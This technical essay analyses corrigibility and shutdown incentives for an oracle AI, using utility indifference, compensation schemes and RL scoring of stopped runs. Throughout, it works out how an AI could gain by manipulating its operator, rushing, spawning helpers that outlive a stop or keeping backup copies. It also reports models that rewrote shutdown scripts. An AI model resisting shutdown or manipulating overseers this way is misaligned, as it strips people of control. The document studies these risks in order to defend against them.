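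Utility indifference can achieve only a weak version of obedience to shutdown requests, in which the agent obeys those that can actually arise given how it behaves. For example, an oracle might halt correctly whenever its work looks alarming, because the operator always stops it then, but have no functioning way to stop at any other time. It would meet the weak standard as long as she never tried to stop it at another time, but it would fail the full standard, which requires that it would halt if she did.

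Proposition 16 in the paper shows that some penalty for failing to shut down produces weak shutdown instructability under four conditions:

- Whatever the agent does to maximise its ordinary reward, on the assumption that no stop is coming, it leaves the human vigilant.
- The same behaviour leaves the agent able to obey a stop if one comes.
- Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the human asks for a shutdown and some chance that she doesn't.
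- Whatever the agent does, shutting it down causes no loss overall.

The proposition does not cover the oracle with the helper, because that oracle fails the second condition. The best way for it to prepare to finish is to start the helper, but once it has done so, it can no longer halt everything.

*Human Control* also considers causal indifference, the method behind the button with a hidden die. This method adds the score expected without a stop to the shutdown reward expected after one, regardless of how likely a stop is. If the oracle loses k for a running helper, working without the helper is worth 0.80 and using it is worth 0.81 − k, so any penalty above 0.01 makes working without it the better choice. The designers can make this penalty as large as they like. If 5 per cent of stops fail anyway, careful work and reassuring the operator both lose 0.05k, so the oracle still gains nothing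 by reassuring her.

Causal indifference therefore needs a weaker condition than the second one above. It only requires that some course of action leave the agent able to obey, because the agent then has a reason to choose it. Designers who use this method for an oracle must also accept its known faults, including strange bets and the question of what an operator does when her button fails.

An example in Appendix F.1 of the paper shows that perfect obedience does not guarantee control. A human wants to shut the AI down half the time, and she asks for a shutdown exactly when she wants one unless the AI manipulates her. Manipulation increases the AI's reward. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the AI manipulates her and then obeys her. Sometimes she fails to ask for a shutdown that she needs, and her expected utility is −1/4, which is lower than if the AI were shut down.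 Protecting the stop mechanism better would not help her, because it already works.

### Stopping the oracle from outside

Many oracles would never get the chance to let their stop mechanism fail. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to make simple, less powerful agents shut down at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or building new agents without buttons. Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car with a physical emergency switch, which is enough if nothing the car controls can damage the switch or keep people from using it.

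An oracle that only reads a question and writes an answer is in a similar position. It cannot start a process on another machine or edit its own code, and hardware outside it can cut the power. Its answer could include a program for somebody to run elsewhere, but by then the oracle would have no computation left to interrupt. It therefore cannot act on the preference described in Theorem 6.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI agents in general. It argues that theory gives no assurance that a stop mechanism inside the agent will work, so regulators should require permissions that limit beforehand what the system can do, and external stop layers that work without the agent's cooperation.

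Tools weaken this protection to different degrees. A web search is over in seconds and leaves little behind. Code that runs inside the oracle's own sandbox, an isolated environment on a computer, stops when the operator shuts the sandbox down. But if the oracle sends a request to another AI service, that service may keep computing after the oracle has halted, and a scheduled job on a rented server could run for months. Holtman says any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection has an unbounded capacity to create or control new ways of acting, and he considers the problem hard at that point.

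Some language models have already interfered with a stop mechanism they could access. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the request to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence. The experiment doesn't test indifference, because these models had no compensation, but it does show that a stop script is a poor safeguard if the system can edit it.

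Designers can keep some of the protection by controlling how helpers run. For example, they could let the oracle start outside processes only through a gateway that it cannot modify. Each process would need a new permit from the gateway every ten seconds and would halt without one. When the operator stopped the oracle, the gateway would stop issuing permits, and every helper would halt within ten seconds. A lost signal would also halt a helper instead of leaving it running. The gateway has to enforce this, because an indifferent oracle would use a helper without a permit if that helper were slightly more accurate. The designers also have to close every other route to the outside, which becomes harder with each tool they add.

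### Giving the stop mechanism a value of its own

The alternative is to build a system with an incentive to keep its stop mechanism working. Holtman claims that his safety layer gives agents an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, and that it meets all five requirements set out by Soares and colleagues, including the one about obedient helpers. His proofs cover a large set of what he calls non-hostile universes. Hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features, and he leaves open how an agent should behave after a successful attack. He also notes that an agent described in one of his later papers satisfies every requirement but is still less open to correction than people would like.

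An agent might also protect its off switch because the switch is useful to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell in which an agent is unsure what its true goal is and treats the human as a source of information about it. If the human switches the agent off, this is evidence that continuing would have been bad by the agent's own standards, so the agent has a reason to keep the switch working. The argument holds only if the agent is suitably uncertain and the human is reasonably rational. It can also fail if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, because the agent may then prefer to disable the switch, get the information, and decide for itself.

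This reasoning has little force for an oracle with a fixed grader, because the oracle's goal is its score and being stopped gives it no information about that goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects more generally that the agent in the off-switch game must already be trying to optimise a human's utility, and that nobody knows how to ensure this. It instead proposes a transformation that designers could apply to any goal.

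Other designs rank the stop mechanism above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five utilities that reward it, in descending order of weight, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The second utility penalizes any change in the predicted chance that the switch works. In the basic game, the assistant can act at once and disable the switch, wait for the human's decision, or turn itself off. Theorem 1 shows that the assistant waits and leaves the switch alone if the task utility is bounded and the weights are far enough apart.

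The second utility would rule out the oracle's helper, which reduces the chance of a complete halt from 1 to 0 and adds only 0.01 to the score. But the weights are finite, so smaller trades remain possible. If the switch has three times the weight of the score and the other utilities are equal, the oracle would still accept a helper that reduced the chance of a complete halt by 0.003, because it would lose 0.009 on the switch and gain 0.01 on the score. This cannot happen in Nayebi's basic game, where waiting leaves the switch exactly as it was, but an oracle with many tools could often face such trades.

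Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The chance of a violation stays bounded if the system learns each utility accurately enough and plans nearly optimally. The problem then becomes collecting enough good training data, which he regards as an ordinary machine-learning task. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent will ever violate the requirements after an attacker has modified it arbitrarily, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

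Benavoli and colleagues remove such trades by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority. Their system compares options first by whether they respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No gain in accuracy could then justify the helper. They show that this solves the shutdown problem in theory, but acknowledge that the rule would be hard to learn from examples of human preferences. The value of shutting down has to depend on what the human has just said, because she wants the system off when she says "shut down" and running when she tells it to continue.

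Strict priority can also go wrong in the other direction. Soares and colleagues warn in a footnote against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", since it might spend valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it could shut down. An oracle that ranked the chance of a complete halt above everything else would do this. Another check of the stop channel might raise that chance from 0.9998 to 0.9999, and since any such gain would take priority over accuracy, the oracle might never answer the question.

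A threshold avoids both the small trades and the endless checking. *Human Control* proposes an algorithm that maximises ordinary reward subject to constraints on obedience, vigilance and caution. Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the human, so a designer who could specify them exactly would hardly need the stop button. Obedience does not, so the designers could require at least a 0.999 chance that a stop halts everything and let the oracle choose the most accurate method that qualifies. The oracle would then work without the helper, at an accuracy of 0.80, and compensation would still keep it indifferent to being stopped.

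As with a penalty, the oracle would still gain 0.01 from any helper the constraint failed to cover. The designers would have to define precisely what counts as halting everything, including whether a request already sent to another company's server is still part of the oracle.

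## What happens when the estimates are wrong

The oracle is indifferent to an interruption only if its compensation equals the score it expected from finishing. Designers will rarely get this figure exactly right. How much an error matters depends on what the oracle would have to give up to exploit it.

### How large an error is safe

Suppose that whenever the operator stops the oracle, it receives its expected score plus an error e, which is positive for an overpayment and negative for an underpayment. An approach with accuracy v and a chance p of interruption is then worth

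(1 − p)v + p(v + e) = v + pe.

Now compare careful work with another approach that lowers accuracy by L and changes the chance of interruption by d. The oracle prefers the other approach when

e × d > L.

Looking suspicious lowers the oracle's accuracy by 0.02 and raises the chance of interruption by 0.65, so it benefits the oracle if the reward for being interrupted is too high by more than 0.02 / 0.65, or about 0.031. Rushing lowers accuracy by 0.1 and the chance of interruption by 0.2, so it benefits the oracle only if that reward is too low by more than 0.5. Adding a few reassuring sentences also lowers the chance of interruption by 0.2 but lowers accuracy by only 0.001, so it benefits the oracle if the reward is too low by more than 0.005.

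These figures support the point by Soares and colleagues that the less an agent loses by manipulation, the more exact the compensation has to be. In Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad restates it, the agent loses nothing by manipulation, so any error, however small, gives it a reason to cause or prevent the button press.

The rule assumes that compensation depends on the oracle's approach. Flat compensation leaves less room for error. Its upper limit was about 0.803, only 0.003 above the correct value, because an oracle that looks suspicious then loses accuracy only in the 10% of its runs that finish.

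Designers can also make errors harder to exploit. If the oracle can reassure the operator, e has to stay between −0.005 and 0.031. If it cannot send her text while it works and can avoid a stop only by rushing, the lower limit falls to −0.5. The designers could then deliberately aim 0.2 too low, and an error of up to 0.2 in either direction from that target would do no harm.

Random errors are harmless only if the oracle cannot predict them. Suppose the compensation for being stopped is 0.1 too high on half of all questions and 0.1 too low on the rest. If the oracle cannot tell these questions apart, the expected error is zero and it works carefully. If it can, it acts suspiciously to get stopped when the compensation is too high, and reassures the operator when it is too low.

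Even rounding can matter when two options are almost equally good. In the first version of his factory simulation, Holtman found that limited numerical precision delayed the button press by one time step in a few runs.

### Learning from completed runs

Designers might estimate the compensation from past runs, but they can only grade the runs that finished. Suppose the operator stops a quarter of all runs, and all of these are on hard questions. Of every thousand runs, 500 easy and 250 hard ones finish, with an average score of

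(500 × 0.95 + 250 × 0.65) / 750 = 0.85.

The stopped runs would have averaged a reward of 0.65 if they had continued. If the designers give the oracle a reward of 0.85 for every interruption, that is 0.2 too much, more than six times the error that makes it worthwhile for the oracle to look suspicious.

The result resembles managing the news, but it can happen without the oracle causing it. The designers want an accurate estimate but base it on an unrepresentative sample. The oracle can also make the sample less representative. Once it recognises a hard question, it gets more reward by looking suspicious, which leads the operator to stop 90 per cent of hard runs instead of half. The completed runs then average about 0.92, and if the designers update their estimate from these runs, the excess reward for being stopped grows to 0.27. Later data does not correct the mistake, because the stopped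 runs leave no answers to grade.

Separate estimates for easy and hard questions would solve the problem in this example, because 250 hard runs still finish and have an accuracy of 0.65. This fix requires the designers to know why the operator stops runs. If she reacts to something they have not recorded, the stopped hard runs may still differ from the completed ones.

A more reliable method is to let a random sample of stopped runs finish where the operator can't see them, as with the button that occasionally fails. The designers need about 950 such runs to estimate an accuracy of 0.65 to within 0.031 (two standard errors), and about 36,000 to estimate it to within 0.005. If the button fails once in a thousand presses and the operator presses it on a quarter of questions, collecting 950 runs takes about 3.8 million questions.

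Designers could let stops fail more often during training, when the questions can be harmless. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a schedule in which the agent obeys an interruption signal with a probability that rises towards 1 as training continues, so interruptions never make up all of its experience. The aim, taken from Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, is for the agent to learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, achieves this if the agent's exploration meets certain conditions. The guarantee applies in the limit of endless training, so designers cannot use it to work out how many runs they need.

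### Why the true figure can be the wrong payment

Armstrong and O'Rourke require the compensation to come from the oracle's own model, so even a perfect estimate of the oracle's accuracy can give the wrong amount. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) extends this requirement to several agents with different beliefs, each of which needs a correction based on its own probabilities.

The overconfident oracle puts its chance of being right at 0.9 instead of 0.8. If the designers set its compensation at 0.8, it expects 0.1 less from being stopped than from finishing. Under the tolerance rule, it still does not rush, because 0.1 × 0.2 is less than the 0.1 it would lose in accuracy, but it does reassure the operator. Compensation of 0.9 removes its incentive to do so. The error e in the tolerance rule is therefore the gap between what the oracle expects to receive if stopped and what it expects from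 finishing.

Other false beliefs may do no harm. If e is zero, the value v + pe does not depend on p, so an oracle that badly misjudges the chance of an interruption behaves just like one that knows it.

Because the compensation for being stopped is based on the AI's own beliefs, errors in those beliefs carry over into its reward. The overconfident oracle is credited with 225 correct answers over 250 stopped runs that would have produced only 200, so its total is no longer a good measure of its accuracy. In Carey's game, the AI with the sign error receives a reward of 54 when its makers stop it before it reaches an outcome that is worth −50 to them. A smaller reward would better reflect the outcome's actual value, but it would give the AI a reason to avoid being stopped.

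Designers who discover that the oracle is overconfident should correct its beliefs before reducing its compensation. If they succeed, the oracle expects 0.8 from finishing, and compensation calculated from its own model also falls to 0.8.

### When the oracle is certain of a stop

The adjustment term averages over runs that nobody stops, so an oracle that is certain it will be stopped has to divide zero by zero. Armstrong warned in 2010 that the resulting errors could depend on how programmers implement the method.

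One natural implementation treats the undefined result as zero. Suppose the operator always announces a stop one second in advance. The oracle is then certain of every stop by the time it happens, so it receives no compensation. Careful work is worth 0.6 and rushing 0.665, the same as if there were no compensation scheme.

The estimate becomes unreliable even before the oracle is certain that it will be stopped. Suppose the operator's finger is on the button and the oracle gives itself one chance in 10,000 of finishing. It estimates the compensation by simulating 10,000 continuations. On average, only one of them reaches an answer, and more than a third of the time none does. If exactly one does, the compensation is that run's score, either 0 or 1. That run is also likely to be unusual, since it may have finished only because the button was broken.

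An oracle that is certain it won't be stopped also has no defined expectation for its shutdown utility, which the penalty part of the adjustment term requires. This matters only if somebody stops it anyway, which could happen if the oracle wrongly concluded that nobody was on duty.

Armstrong's quantum measurement prevents the first problem by keeping the outcome uncertain until the end. Causal indifference avoids both problems, so *Human Control* drops the requirement that every instruction have a positive probability. The method considers what would follow if something outside the agent's control set the instruction. This is defined even for an instruction the agent never expects. The corrective reward also avoids the division. Both methods then depend on predictions about runs that the oracle believes will not happen, and such predictions are especially hard to check.

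### Stops that the formula does not cover

The calculations so far assume that the operator permanently ends a run by pressing a button. Other events can also prevent or delay an answer, and the oracle may not be indifferent to them even if its compensation for the button is perfect.

If an oracle is compensated only when someone presses the stop button, it receives nothing when a power cut ends the run. Suppose power cuts affect 2 per cent of careful runs and 0.4 per cent of rushed ones. Rushing to avoid them saves only about 0.013 of expected reward, which is less than the oracle loses in accuracy. But if it can keep a backup copy on another machine, and doing so lowers its expected reward by 0.001, the copy saves 0.016. The copy would also survive if the operator cut the power deliberately. The designers can remove this incentive by compensating the oracle for every loss of power. This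 works for a planning oracle even if it is no longer running when the credit is given, because it acts on what it expects beforehand.

The oracle may resist being slowed down more than being stopped, even though a slowdown is milder. Suppose the operator halves its computing speed and keeps the same deadline, which lowers its accuracy, and so its expected reward, from 0.8 to 0.7. The oracle would receive 0.8 in compensation for a complete stop, but it receives none for a slowdown because the run continues. If adding reassuring sentences reduces the probability of a slowdown by 0.2, the oracle gains 0.02 in expected reward and loses 0.001 for adding them. The designers therefore have to add 0.1 to its reward when the operator slows it down, or extend the deadline so that it loses nothing.

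If the operator pauses a run and later resumes it, the oracle can be rewarded twice. It receives 0.8 for the pause and then expects another 0.8 from finishing, so it has a strong reason to get itself paused. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) solves this by correcting the reward at every change, including a change back. Each correction is the value of continuing under the old reward minus the value of continuing under the new one. If the reward while paused is zero, the oracle receives 0.8 at the pause and loses 0.8 when the run resumes. If the delay has reduced its accuracy to 0.7, it loses only 0.7 on resumption and expects 0.7 from finishing, so its total is still 0.8.

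Holtman proves that such an agent always acts as though its current reward function will never change. An oracle built this way would spend no effort saving its notes before a pause, because it plans as if no pause were coming. It would not protect them during the pause either, because it then plans as if the run will never resume. The operator would have to save the oracle's state from outside.

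In a rollback, the operator restores the oracle to an earlier state. Suppose the oracle has learned that a question is easy, and she returns it to the start. It forgets what it learned, but the question is still easy, so with enough time it still has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly and needs no compensation. However, the restored oracle would estimate its chance at 0.8. If the designers subtract that estimate from the earlier 0.95, they give it a reward of 0.15 for no loss, and it has a reason to seek rollbacks on easy questions. On hard questions the same mistake deducts 0.15, so it avoids rollbacks. Holtman's correction takes both values from the same state of the world. For a rollback, this has to be the state just before the operator restores the oracle, and the designers have to keep the record of any compensation outside the oracle's memory.

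The operator may also withhold a finished answer. If the grader scores only released answers, the oracle then loses its whole expected score, and the compensation for halted computations does not apply. Suppose she withholds one careful answer in ten but releases every bland one, and blandness lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.78. Careful answers then have an expected score of 0.72, so the oracle makes its answers bland. This incentive affects what the answer says as well as how the oracle computes it. The designers can fix this without an estimate, because the answer exists and the grader can score it even if the operator withholds it.

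The last case involves several copies of the oracle. Armstrong's *Indifference* describes two self-driving cars that train for a race on a track with patches of ice. If a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it for the interruption. Each car is indifferent to its own interruption but is likely to win if its rival is slowed down, so one car learns to force the other onto the ice.

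Copies of an oracle could do the same if they competed for a single point. Suppose each of two copies has a 0.4 chance of winning the point, and either would have a 0.8 chance alone. Each can then gain 0.4 by making the other look suspicious enough to be stopped, for example by putting alarming text in their shared notes. Armstrong's remedy is to correct every agent's reward when the operator interrupts any of them. In his race, the braked car receives 0.6 because that was its chance of winning, and the other car loses 0.6 because its chance rises from 0.4 to 1. The same correction would subtract 0.4 from the surviving copy's reward.

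If the copies cooperate and share one score, the compensatory reward for stopping one should equal only the resulting drop in their joint chance of success, which may be close to zero if the other can finish alone. In the comments on Armstrong's post, David Manheim objected that designers would have to know a great deal about every agent to calculate such corrections, and that an agent that joined later could break the others' indifference. The objection is less serious for copies the designers start themselves, but it applies fully to an oracle that works alongside another company's system.

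### Who should supply the estimate

The estimate would naturally come from the oracle, because the compensation has to match the oracle's own model. Armstrong expected an AI to be much better than people at sorting possible worlds by their history, which his method requires. But if the designers simply based the compensation on the figure the oracle reported, the oracle would always report 1. Looking suspicious would then be worth 0.978 to it, more than the 0.85 it would get from careful work.

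A penalty for wrong reports on completed runs reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. If the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the score, an oracle that expects a score of 0.8 and has a 0.25 chance of being interrupted does best by reporting about 0.97. When a stop is likely, the oracle can exaggerate even more, because the run probably won't finish and trigger the penalty.

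The designers therefore have to take the figure directly from the calculation the oracle uses to choose its approach. They can do this if the oracle is a program that computes expected scores explicitly, but a neural network may not contain a single number they can read. Armstrong's check compares the average utilities of halted and unhalted worlds. Both averages depend on the oracle's own probabilities, so the check would reveal a mistake in the correction but not a false belief.

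A separate estimator is a second program that predicts the final score from a partial run. The oracle cannot edit the estimator's predictions, and people can test them on completed runs. But the estimator may lack information that the oracle has. Suppose the estimator predicts 0.8. If the oracle discovers that its method has failed and its chance of success has fallen to 0.3, being interrupted gives it 0.5 more than it would expect from finishing. If it has just found a proof and its chance is 0.99, being interrupted gives it 0.19 less, which is enough to give it a reason to reassure the operator so that it can finish.

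An estimator that reads the oracle's working is as open to manipulation as an operator who supplies the figure herself. If the chance of interruption is 0.25, the oracle gains 0.025 per question by raising the estimate by 0.1, even if it doesn't change that chance. It would therefore accept any smaller loss of accuracy to raise the estimate. The oracle can't manipulate an estimator this way if the estimator uses only the question and the elapsed time, but such an estimate leaves out everything the oracle learns during the run, so it has the same weakness as a flat payment.

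Designers could set the reward for being stopped to the oracle's own estimate of what it would get by finishing, and use the separate estimator to monitor that estimate, ideally with data from hidden runs. If the two estimates begin to diverge, the oracle may have become overconfident, or it may be inflating the estimate it reports. An overconfident oracle needs a more accurate model, and lowering the reward before it has one would give it a reason to avoid being stopped. If the oracle is inflating its estimate, the reward is already higher than what it expects from finishing, and the designers should reduce it.

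## Training and testing for indifference

The compensation formulas add a term to the oracle's utility function. Today's language models, the closest existing systems to an oracle, have no written utility function to add it to. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, and its designers cannot write into them a credit of 0.8 for being stopped. They do control training, so compensation has to reach the model through the scores used in training.

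Training for indifference belongs in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a question, and a grader scores them. The training program then compares each score with a baseline, such as the average score on that question. It makes the tokens in above-baseline answers more likely and those in below-baseline answers less likely, and it makes no change for an answer that equals the baseline.

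Stops are common during training because developers limit the length of answers to save computing time. They have to decide how to score unfinished answers, and their papers compare several rules with the goal of making training faster or steadier. Interpreting these rules as rewards for being stopped is an extrapolation from the theory in the earlier sections.

### Scoring a stopped run

The simplest scoring rule treats an unfinished answer as a failure. *DAPO* (2025) describes a method for training an open language model, Qwen2.5-32B, on competition mathematics. The method scores a correct answer 1 and any other answer −1, and by default it also penalises answers that exceed the length limit.

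Giving 0 to any answer that hits a length limit teaches a model to finish in time. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run in which about 40 per cent of answers at first hit the limit and scored 0. The model could raise its average score by finishing more answers within the limit or by getting more of the finished ones right. Accuracy on the finished answers began to improve only after step 100. Developers may not mind this, since they often want shorter answers. But if they also gave 0 to answers that an operator stopped, they would train an oracle to rush, like the one in the running example.

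Developers can instead leave unfinished answers out of the update. In *DAPO*, this change raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 per cent. The paper's explanation is that the penalty had confused the model by punishing sound reasoning for its length.

Leaving a run out of the model's update has the same effect as giving it a score equal to the baseline, because each run changes the model in proportion to its score minus the baseline. Suppose a model answers one question 20 times, and five runs are stopped, twelve are right and three are wrong. The baseline, which is the average score, is 12/20 = 0.6 if stopped runs count as zeros and 12/15 = 0.8 if they are ignored. Both figures lie in the range where a fixed score for stopped runs makes careful work the best choice.

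A baseline for each question also adjusts the reward to the question's difficulty. But like a flat reward, it doesn't adjust to what happens during a run, so training favours stalling whenever a run goes badly.

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling over-length answers. Leaving them out of training produced the longest answers, and a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit produced the shortest. We would expect this if models learned to stall, but answers could also lengthen because training no longer discouraged long ones.

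The rule closest to compensation credits a stopped run with the estimated value of continuing. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out for agents in simulated worlds. The training target y for a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′ is

y = r, if the task itself has ended,
y = r + γv(s′), if something else cut the run short.

Here v(s′) is the estimated value of carrying on from s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

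In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. It lost a point for each move, and every run ended after three steps. An agent that learned to treat the cut-off as the end of the task always headed for the nearest goal. An agent that added the estimated value headed for the more valuable goal. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot trained in runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

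Pardo and colleagues apply the second line of the formula to any stop that isn't part of the task. If a time limit is part of the task, they count it as a real ending and show the agent how much time remains. An oracle's designers could make the same distinction, treating a deadline they want the oracle to meet as an ending and an operator's stop as an interruption. The method needs reliable predictions, so the agent must have explored enough situations to learn their value.

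*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) brings a similar estimate into language-model training. A second network, the value model, predicts the final score from a partial answer. At each token the program calculates

δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

which is the change in the predicted score when r is zero. An answer that hits the limit has no next token yet, so the method assumes that V(next) equals V(now). Since r is also zero until the answer is complete, δ is zero at the cut. The cut itself neither rewards nor punishes the model, while earlier tokens still earn credit for any improvement in the prediction.

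A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62 per cent on the AIME, compared with 60 for the best rival method in the same table, so training on estimates need not harm accuracy. The conditions were favourable, though, because the program cut answers at 8,000 tokens and resumed them in the next round, up to 24,000. The value model could therefore be trained on how the answers ended, whereas an operator's stop leaves no ending to train on.

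During training, designers can avoid the estimate by letting a hidden copy of the stopped run finish and using its score. This takes computing time but needs no value model. The table compares the four rules in the running example, with a baseline of 0.8. In the last column, the chance of a correct answer has fallen to 0.3.

| Score for a stopped run | Careful work | Rushing | Gain from being stopped after a failed method |
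|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.600 | 0.665 | −0.3 |
| Left out of the update | 0.800 | 0.705 | +0.5 |
| Estimated value of continuing | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Score of a hidden copy | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0 on average |

### When a stop is evidence of failure

Compensation may weaken training, because some stops are useful feedback. In *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a monitor stops an answer when the model has been choosing tokens to which it assigned low probability and the predicted score is low. The stopped run receives a reward of −1. The monitor adjusts its threshold to stop about a quarter of all runs.

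A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this monitor scored 46.3 per cent on the AIME. It scored 43.7 per cent when the stops carried no penalty and 42.4 per cent when they came at random at the same rate. The penalty seems to help because most of the stopped runs were failing. But the 2.6-point gain is worth less than one of the competition's 30 problems, so it is weak evidence of what designers would lose by removing the penalty.

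To count mistaken stops, Li and colleagues marked where the monitor would have stopped each run and let the run continue. In an average batch, 2.7 per cent of runs reached a correct answer after the point where the monitor would have stopped them. If the monitor stopped a quarter of all runs, about one in nine of those would have succeeded. The right compensation for a stop by this monitor would then average about 0.11, far below what the oracle would in effect receive if those runs were left out.

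Penalizing a model for looking uncertain might also teach it to look certain even when it isn't. Li and colleagues found that their smaller model's spread of probabilities over possible next tokens narrowed more slowly than in ordinary training. This is somewhat reassuring, but they concede that their monitor is slow to catch a model that is confidently wrong.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

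In their 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents, Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning rules would keep an agent from learning to seek or avoid interruptions that override its actions. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), Q-learning does this without modification. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, and policy-gradient methods do not, though a simple change sometimes fixes them.

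Q-learning and Sarsa are closely related algorithms that differ in one step. Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Sarsa instead adds the value of the action actually taken next, even if someone forced it. Suppose that halfway through careful work the oracle can continue, which is worth 0.8, or halt, which is worth 0, and the operator forces a halt a quarter of the time. Q-learning values careful work at 0.8, the value of continuing, while Sarsa values it at 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Q-learning values rushing at 0.7, and Sarsa values it at 0.665. Q-learning therefore trains the oracle to work carefully, while Sarsa trains it to rush.

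The Q-learning result depends on how the program records a stop. If it records that the operator forced a halt, the value of continuing stays at 0.8. If it records that the oracle chose to continue and received nothing, that value falls to 0.6 and the oracle trained with Q-learning also rushes.

Leike and colleagues tested both kinds of rule in a small grid. An agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step, and each run lasted at most 100 steps. To reach the goal, the agent had to cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption held it until the run ended. It could take a slightly longer path to step on a button that disabled the interruption first.

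The researchers trained A2C, a policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it. They first had to change Rainbow to learn from the forced action instead of the one it had proposed. They ran each method from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the result applies to agents that had learned the task well.

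The experiment is old and used a tiny grid, but it is still relevant because language-model training mostly relies on policy-gradient methods. *DAPO* and *ESPO* both describe methods of this kind. We shouldn't expect them to ignore interruptions unless designers change how stopped runs are scored.

Leike and colleagues measured safety using only the reward from uninterrupted runs. They warn that this measure can fail if the agent knows beforehand whether it will be interrupted, and that training on it could introduce a bias. An oracle trained this way could raise its average reward by getting its low-reward runs stopped.

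### Language models that expect a stop

The shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues put current language models in a situation like the oracle's by warning them that a stop was coming while work remained. Benavoli and colleagues connect some models' resistance with expected utility, but that doesn't explain the effect of the system prompt well. The system prompt is the text in which a developer sets a model's standing rules, and moving the instruction to allow shutdown into it doesn't make finishing the tasks more valuable. If the system prompt takes precedence, models should have more reason to obey the instruction there and should resist less, but most resisted more.

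A conflict between instructions may explain some of the resistance. A model told to finish three tasks and to accept a shutdown after the first cannot fully obey both instructions. If it puts the tasks first, it may have misjudged what the user wants without having any stake of its own in continuing. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary what the model loses by stopping while keeping the instructions the same. Compensation would help reduce resistance caused by scoring but would do little to correct a misread instruction.

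Thornley's work suggests a different target for training. Besides the theorem about preference and resistance, he proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its button is pressed. To avoid this, he and several co-authors train agents to have no preference about when a run ends, while still doing as well as possible in a run of any given length.

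Their method puts an agent through a series of short runs in which it can choose when each run ends. The reward for a run is the number of points the agent collected divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. This reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length within the series, so the agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting all the points it can in each run. In simple gridworlds, agents learned to do roughly that.

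An oracle trained this way should not give anything up to make its runs longer or shorter. In theory it also has an advantage over an indifferent oracle, which would change its chance of being stopped for even a tiny gain. An agent that has no preference between two lengths can still have none after a small bonus is added to one of them. However, choosing lengths at random makes answers less accurate. If an oracle rushed half of its runs in the running example, its accuracy would be 0.75 instead of 0.8. Designers would have to confine the randomness to training, and gridworld results are weak evidence about whether the lack of preference would carry over to a language model.

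### What current guidance leaves untested

Regulators and companies focus on the stop mechanism itself. Once it applies, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, asks for circuit breakers and one-click control of highly autonomous systems. Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running kill switches on separate infrastructure that an agent cannot tamper with.

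Some guidance also matches the response to the severity of the problem. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and keeps a permanent kill switch for critical cases. Other frameworks call for a way to undo what an agent has done. A compensated oracle would need separate compensation for each of these steps.

Developers can follow all of this guidance and still have an oracle that rushes. To check for this, they need to test how the oracle behaves before any stop.

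### A test plan

The first test varies the chance of interruption that the oracle expects. Designers ask it the same questions after announcing a 0, 5, 25 or 50 per cent risk that a run of normal length will be stopped. The risk has to build up over time, because if a random draw at the start decides whether a run is stopped, even an uncompensated oracle has no reason to hurry. Designers should let stopped runs finish out of sight so that they can grade every answer.

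If a rushed answer is a fifth as likely to be stopped as a careful one, the uncompensated oracle of the running example starts rushing when the announced risk of being stopped reaches about 15 per cent. Its accuracy should therefore fall from 0.8 in the 5 per cent condition to 0.7 in the 25 per cent condition, and its answers should get shorter. An indifferent oracle's accuracy and answer length should stay the same. With about 300 questions in each condition, designers would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the drop in accuracy.

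Reassuring the operator lowers an oracle's accuracy by only 0.001, and detecting so small a drop would take about 2.5 million questions per condition. The designers should therefore have someone who doesn't know the announced risk count the runs in which the oracle reassures the operator or pleads with her. About 430 runs per condition are enough to detect a rise in this behaviour from 5 to 10 per cent of runs.

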